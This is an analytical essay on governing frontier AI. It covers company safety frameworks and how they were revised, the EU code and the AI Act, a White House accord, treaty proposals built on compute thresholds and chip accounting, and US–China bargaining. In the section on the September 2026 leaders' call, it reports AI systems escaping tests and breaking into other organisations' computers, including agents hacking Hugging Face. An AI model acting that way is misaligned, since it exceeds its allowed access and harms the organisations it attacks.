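American and Chinese companies have both signed the Seoul commitments, an advantage over any AI treaty that governments have discussed so far. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, explaining how it would test its models for severe dangers and what it would do if it found them.

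Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six other signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments had not, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the commitments.

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that copied the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could do much better without inventing anything. (SaferAI had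 helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

The frameworks lost marks mainly for vagueness. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development, and many didn't say who would decide. None did well at defining how much risk it would accept. These scores measure the documents, not what companies do, so a company's score may not reflect how careful it is. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

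A company can also rewrite its promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks by seven developers. About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement said the company had sharpened its thresholds.

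The developers also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, weakenings made up slightly less than half of all the changes. It is more troubling that the companies explained so little. When developers published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not specifically identify 64 percent of the important changes. The figure falls to 30 percent if an account gets credit for naming the kind of commitment that changed. Weakenings were more likely to go unexplained than improvements.

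Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. This is a weakness, especially since Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. The broad direction of the findings is probably right, because anyone can check the public quotations, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Did companies keep their promises?

The best study of whether companies kept their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The 16 signatories averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 percent.

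Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. The body of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit only the lower figure. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many because they had no models that made either.

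The scores also cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. The members may have taken the commitments more seriously, or they may have promised things they were already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a promise, companies report publicly what they have changed because of it.

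The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but depends more on opinion. Seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers complained that four leading developers, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

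Mistral's last place is still a problem for supporters of voluntary codes, because the company had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how effective safety frameworks are, partly because outsiders have little information and there is no standard audit.

### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU code differs from the other texts because a company that refuses to sign it still has to obey the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code explains in more detail how to do this. A signatory must review its safety framework at least once a year and send any update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days.

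Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

A company can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to Stelling and colleagues. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) goes further and describes a "presumption of conformity", under which the regulator would have to assume that a company following the code was obeying the Act. The Act supports the first account, since it reserves that presumption for formal European technical standards. In practice, a signatory knows roughly what the AI Office will ask for, while Meta, which has not signed, has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

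Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives the code much more weight than a promise made at a summit. But the Commission has not yet shown that it will impose a large fine on an American company, and doing so would risk retaliation from Washington.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats the accord as a light approach that Trump called self-policing.

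Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to keep them from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team and an outside auditor are to check these controls, and a committee of independent directors is to oversee the work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit as one that tests a company against relevant standards and verifies its claims, with deep access to information that isn't public. Under the Accord, auditors check only whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as planned. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. The companies will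 meet to write the standards themselves.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

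These dates make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its word, which the 2023 commitments largely failed to do. But a company faces no penalty for missing them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a developer that lied about its audits, but probably not against one that quietly hired a lenient auditor. The Accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

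### Does soft law harden?

Defenders of soft law say that it is fast, draws on the companies' knowledge and can later become binding. They are clearly right about speed. The UN took six years to produce the Guiding Principles, and France took another six to put part of them into law. But only 16 months after the Seoul summit, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. The legislators could also see from existing frameworks what companies could do, so the industry could hardly claim that the requirement was impractical.

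Critics say that companies write their own rules and that reluctant companies stay out. This is partly true of the California law, under which a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of a framework it writes itself. A developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can violate, and a fine of that size is small for a leading developer. Zhu did not find that developers weakened their frameworks more often after the law took effect in January 2026, but there have been too few revisions since then to tell.

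Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Voluntary promises may also delay a law if politicians believe the promises have solved the problem. The Accord could have that effect, although its signatories would find it awkward to oppose a bill that required only what they had already promised.

In the security and shipping industries, private standards worked best when somebody with power over the company made them a condition of business, as a government buyer did for guards and insurers did for ships. Insurers could do the same for AI developers by requiring an audit before selling them a policy. But insurers have little reason to study the risk unless developers are likely to pay for the harm their models cause, which depends mostly on liability law. Some American insurers have instead asked regulators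 for permission to exclude AI from their policies.

A regulator's approval is probably the most promising condition for frontier AI. China already requires companies to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, and the EU can restrict models sold in its market. If American and Chinese developers agreed on a good safety test, both governments could write it into their own rules without signing a treaty. But neither government would have a legal obligation to the other, so Washington could drop the test the next year and Beijing would have no legal grounds to complain.

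## What would a treaty make a government do to its AI companies?

If the United States and China put a safety test into a treaty, each would be obligated to the other to impose it on its own developers. Three detailed proposals describe how governments might do this. They differ mainly in how much the companies would have to give up and whether they would have to admit foreign inspectors.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

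Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. This is jurisdictional certification, and they borrow it partly from ICAO, the aviation agency. The scheme would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and has a domestic regulator apply them to developers.
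3. The organisation checks the state's rules and regulator, and certifies the state if they are good enough.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.
5. After some time to prepare, a state must have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step is optional, but it gives governments a reason to help punish offenders, a cost they often leave to others. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would put its own exports at risk.

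Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Banks are warier of customers from countries on its lists, even though it can't fine the banks. Pakistan was on one of these lists from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. The United States has never been listed, although the task force criticised its rules on anonymous companies for years. An AI organisation would probably find it just as hard to withdraw a certificate from the country with the most frontier developers.

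The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers could not tell which goods it covered, just as they could not tell which circuit boards had been cleaned with CFCs. Governments could more easily block the sale of the model itself.

Companies might like this scheme best of the three, because they would normally deal only with their own regulator. Trager and colleagues worry that states would use an international inspectorate to gain access to leading laboratories' technology. The organisation would monitor companies directly only in states that asked it to, for instance because they lacked the experts.

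The scheme covers civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues chose this scope because companies do most frontier development and because they expected military arms control to be slower. Private leadership therefore makes this treaty look feasible, even though it is supposed to make a treaty impossible. But a government could remove a project from the scheme by taking it over for military use.

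### Chips in exchange for regulation

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes using advanced chips to reward both companies and countries. He starts with domestic rules that apply once a training run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times what OpenAI needed for GPT-4. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation by a chip. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas people often discover what a model can do only after training.

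A company would first have to tell its government about any planned training run above the threshold. Later the regulator might ask for a written case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually it might be able to refuse permission. The company would also report on its security, and independent testers would examine the model before release. Auditors would receive anonymised records of how the largest data centres used their chips. A company that refused to cooperate could not acquire enough chips for a frontier run.

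Belfield would then add two international agreements. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, and a Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified.

The supply chain makes a chip ban plausible. Belfield points out that only one to three companies in the world can do many of the steps in making advanced chips, while the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But a ban would put little pressure on the United States, and it may put less on China each year, since China has been building its own chip industry in response to American export controls.

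Belfield built the American part of the plan on an executive order by President Biden that made developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### A ban on larger models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model, so it could not train a model like that again, but people could keep using existing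 models.

Governments would have to find the AI chips on their territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is a Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

In a large training run, an H100 does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, sixteen unmonitored H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could hardly break the ban. But they would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. A run of that size takes some 7,000 chip-hours, which might cost $20,000 to rent. Universities and small start-ups can afford that, so the authorities would have to supervise far more than a few frontier developers.

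The draft also limits research, because better algorithms could let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit on computation. Governments would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. This seems by far the hardest duty to enforce, because governments can't detect new ideas by tracking electricity use, as they can with large data centres.

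*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the think-tank researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes a milder approach for the United States. The government would specify the point at which the automation of AI research becomes dangerous, and would give companies that passed it incentives to move people and chips from the riskiest research to safer work. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm.

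Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would hurt the industry and financial markets, give up America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will probably reject the ban, but could still use the chip monitoring to enforce a higher threshold.

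| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States that want certification, and companies through national law | States that want chips, and companies through national law | Member states, and through them anyone with many AI chips or doing restricted research |
| What a company reports | Whatever its regulator needs to apply the agreed standards | Planned runs, security, chip use and test results | Its chips, and any run above 10²² FLOP |
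| Who inspects | National regulator, while the international body checks the state | National regulator and auditors, with international audits possible later | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips, plus each state's intelligence agencies |
| Protection of trade secrets | Foreign inspectors normally stay out | Records are anonymised, and some checks don't reveal what a chip is computing | Weakest at first, though better chip technology could mean fewer inspections |
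| After a breach | State loses certification and with it access to markets and perhaps chips | Company has its run stopped or loses access to chips, and an uncertified state can't import them | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project |

### Following one training run

Suppose a treaty sets Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company in Texas plans a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company owns 150,000 H100s. It will use 100,000 of them for the run, which will take about 116 days. It will use the rest mostly to answer customers' questions.

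The company begins by applying to an American regulator for a licence. It explains what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will keep the model from being stolen, and when testers will examine it. The procedure is well tested, because nuclear regulators have long required safety cases like this, but nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will have before training it. The workload should be manageable. If ten companies each planned two such training runs a year, regulators around the world would handle 20 applications, a tenth of the number of industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025.

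After granting the licence, the American government declares the training run to the treaty body, with its size, location and dates. The European Union's AI Act already requires a similar step of developers, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. But thieves can also learn from a declaration where a valuable model will be. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level needed to stop organised criminals or dishonest employees. The government might therefore give other states less detail than the company gave its regulator.

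The next step is to account for the chips, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium at Port Hope. Over 116 days, 150,000 chips provide about 417 million chip-hours. If the company declares 278 million for the training run, 120 million for customers and 11 million for repairs and idle time, 8 million are unaccounted for. At the rate used above, those hours would allow about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The company could not have hidden a second, unlicensed run in that gap unless it combined similar gaps from several sites.

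MIRI's draft would leave much less room for error, because the same 8 million hours could train a model more than ten times over its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out even one secret run above that limit, the company's records would have to balance to within about 0.2 percent. A strict threshold therefore makes a treaty harder to verify as well as harder to negotiate.

Only some of the tools for chip accounting exist. Manufacturers give their chips serial numbers, and recent Nvidia data-centre chips can prove their identity cryptographically. But there is no international register to check these identities against, and a register would not help inspectors find chips that a smuggler had kept off it.

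Inspectors then visit the data centre. They can count the machines, compare serial numbers and seal doors, much as nuclear and chemical inspectors do now. Managed access could protect trade secrets, as it does at chemical plants. Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. No government uses this method yet.

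Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will be able to distinguish training from answering customers. Until those devices are ready, they would station inspectors beside the machines. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from answering customers. Developers now do a large part of it by letting a model attempt millions of problems and rewarding its successes, and a chip generating those attempts does much the same work as one serving a customer.

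Specialists differ in how hopeful they are about verification. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. The optimistic view seems right about declared chips, but premature about a secret run inside a busy data centre.

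Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have for several years tested trained models before release, with the companies' consent. A treaty would make these tests compulsory without making them more reliable.

Finally, the other states receive a report. An AI treaty could copy the chemical treaty's reporting procedure almost unchanged. The report might confirm that the run stayed within its licence, that the chips were where they should have been and that the model passed its tests, without explaining how the company built it.

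If the company had doubled the size of its run without permission, the American regulator could stop the run or fine the company. If the regulator did nothing, the United States could lose its certificate under the first proposal or its right to import chips under the second. China could also respond by abandoning the limits itself, which would probably be worse for the United States than either penalty.

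### The leaders' call of September 2026

Several governments want something like these proposals, but most of them do not have the leading developers. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. It carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

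The immediate reason was a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The leaders asked companies for transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give poorer regions access to expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passed certain thresholds.

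The call asks companies for mandatory tests, which is odd because only a government can make a test mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the call is also not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The call does not ask for a slowdown either. Its biggest omission compared with the three proposals is a penalty, such as withholding chips or closing markets.

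*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. Two days before the launch, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry (*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved (interview in Greek in *AI*, enikos.gr). Støre hoped that the G7 would take up the plan, and that Britain would do so when it chaired the G20. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to use that role to broker a global AI agreement.

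The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch called the plan too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that governments already have legal powers they aren't using. But European and American prosecutors can do little about a developer in China, and any treaty would need the same domestic enforcement, so governments have reason to both enforce existing laws and pursue a treaty.

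By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members jointly refuse market access to companies that don't accept testing and audits. This resembles Trager and colleagues' trade condition, but it applies to companies, so it would not need Washington's consent. It would depend on those countries staying united when the United States threatened to retaliate, which many governments failed to do over shipping emissions.

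On 9 November President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a further text, the Paris Call. It was signed by France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and by ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

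According to the text in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the results that aren't sensitive. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For a French company, those standards include the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, where the federal government did not sign the text and has no compulsory safety standards for frontier models, so their promise adds little there until Congress passes some.

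## Can a government promise restraint on its companies' behalf?

A government that signs an AI treaty makes a promise that its developers will have to carry out. Other governments will want a credible commitment, one they have good reason to expect it to keep. They will ask whether it wants to restrain its developers, whether it has the legal and practical power to do so, and whether it would know if a developer broke the rules.

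### A simple model of credibility

Suppose China is deciding whether to join the United States in limiting training runs. Let *c* be the chance that Washington would stop an American developer from breaking the limit. If will, power and knowledge are independent of each other, then:

*c* = chance it wants to enforce × chance it can enforce × chance it would notice a breach

China gains *B* if both countries keep to the limit, and loses *L* if it keeps to the limit but an American developer exceeds it. If *c* is the probability that American developers comply, China's expected gain from joining is *cB* − (1 − *c*)*L*, which is positive when *c* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*).

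If the three chances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, then *c* is 0.504. If *B* is 4 and *L* is 6, China needs *c* to exceed 0.6, so it refuses. If better inspections raise the chance of noticing a breach from 0.7 to 0.9, *c* rises to 0.648 and China joins.

These inputs are made up, so we can't use them to predict what China would do, but multiplying them is still useful. Three chances that each look fairly good combine to give roughly even odds. The result also can't be higher than the lowest of the three, so if China thought there was only a 0.5 chance that Washington wanted to enforce the limit, no improvement in inspections could bring *c* up to 0.6. Reducing the possible loss would also help. If early warning let China respond sooner and cut *L* to 4, China would need a *c* of only 0.5, and the original promise would just be good enough.

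Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a government that wants to enforce a limit will pay for inspectors and one that doesn't will avoid looking for breaches. Suppose a willing government notices 85 percent of breaches and an unwilling one notices 10 percent. The average is still 70 percent, but *c* is now 0.612 and China joins. The model also assumes the worst case, that some developer is certain to try to break the limit.

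### What Washington can order now

The American government can restrict chip exports quickly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect three days later, without a vote in Congress.

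But a developer that buys chips in the United States and trains a model in Texas exports nothing. Officials might be able to stop it from sending the model's weights abroad, but export law gives them little power over the training.

Inside the country, the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work and supply information about their industry. President Biden used the information power for his short-lived reporting rule on large training runs. In February 2026 officials reportedly threatened to use the Act to get Anthropic's Claude model without the company's restrictions. But Congress wrote the Act to make companies produce more for the government. Judges would probably doubt that it lets a president cap what companies produce for everyone else, so a treaty limit would need a new law.

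### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of what the American government can do to a developer that refuses a demand. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

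The government made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

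That law covers the risk that a supplier may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this required malice. The majority disagreed, finding it sufficient that the company could design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

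On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

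Even if the designation stands, it gives the Pentagon a customer's power, not a regulator's. The department can stop using Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. But Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and it can still sell Claude to businesses, consumers and other federal agencies. A law that applied a treaty's limits to every developer would avoid the problem the California judge found, because it would not single out a company for its opinions.

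The dispute is more discouraging as evidence of whether Washington is willing to restrain its companies. The Pentagon punished a developer for restricting its model too much, which would give a foreign government reason to doubt an American promise of restraint. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials warned that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all.

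### *Bond* and the treaty power

Critics of ambitious treaties often cite *Bond v. United States* (2014) as a limit on Congress's power to implement them. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

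Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault, which is normally a matter for the states. The government relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision about a treaty to protect migratory birds. In that case the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it would otherwise lack the power.

All nine justices sided with Bond, but six avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly meant the chemical weapons law to cover purely local crimes. The other three thought the law did cover Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional for that reason. *Missouri v. Holland* therefore still stands, but Congress has to write clearly if it wants a law implementing a treaty to reach ordinary local crimes.

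This is a small obstacle for an AI treaty. Frontier developers buy chips and sell models across state and national borders, so Congress could regulate them under its power over commerce even without a treaty. Individual rights are a more serious limit, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1950s that a treaty can't override them. A licensing requirement for large training runs would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but the limits on research in MIRI's draft treaty might not, at least if they stopped scientists from publishing their work.

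### Brussels and Beijing

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had stronger formal powers over AI models than any American agency. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also impose fines, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion.

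These powers would make a European promise about models on the European market fairly credible, if the Commission proves willing to use them. The EU's promises would be most credible for companies based in Europe, but few of those are at the frontier.

China's treatment of Ant Group shows how much faster its government can move. Ant, a payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, planned to raise about $37 billion in November 2020, which would have been the largest share sale in history. That October, Ma gave a speech criticising financial regulators, who summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant then had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of the company in 2023, and regulators fined it about $1 billion.

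Chinese leaders could probably stop any Chinese AI developer just as quickly. But they let Ant build a huge lending business under light rules for years before acting, so their power doesn't guarantee that they would enforce a limit. A government with few legal constraints can also drop a limit overnight, without a vote or a lawsuit to warn other countries. An American official estimating *c* for China might put power at 0.95 but have very little idea what number to use for will.

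### Bargaining at home and abroad

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose support it needs at home. Putnam defined a country's win-set as the agreements that could win enough support at home. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

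Suppose negotiators are choosing a cap on the compute used in each training run, measured in units of 10²⁶ FLOP. The US Senate would approve any cap from 4 to 10, and China's leaders would accept any from 1 to 5, so the two sides can agree on a cap from 4 to 5. If American developers persuade senators to reject anything below 6, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one.

Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from what he called involuntary defection, in which a government makes a promise sincerely but can't get the support at home to keep it. Companies with enough influence to block a law could cause it without disobeying their government.

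The American Constitution makes this risk unusually high. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 can block it. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the nuclear test-ban treaty, in 1996, but the Senate voted it down three years later. The law implementing an AI treaty would also need a majority in the House of Representatives. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but signing one does not give the president new powers over companies.

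A later president can also withdraw from an agreement. President Obama accepted the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 without a Senate vote, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

Chinese experts seem to expect something similar. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian-language digest of an article in the magazine of that name, describes a quiet consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return when Trump leaves office, if not before. That expectation makes an American promise worth less to China, but it also gives China a reason to act now and seek agreements that a later president might want to keep.

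In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that great powers would comply with an agreement to limit training mainly to protect their reputations, because nobody could force them to. He recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Longer notice would give the remaining members more time to prepare for a withdrawal, and so reduce *L*, but it would leave all members more exposed to the outsider.

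Companies would have a strong interest in how such an agreement ended. Finke expects them to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, whether or not doing so made AI safer. They already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes candidates who want strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The industry is divided about regulation, though, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in 2026.

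### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk, but have promised each other very little about their companies. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" was the White House's preferred term for AI in general (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

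Less than a week later the United States announced its new chip rule, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that by then the governments had agreed only in principle to explore a way to notify each other about incidents, and that its scope was still unclear. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

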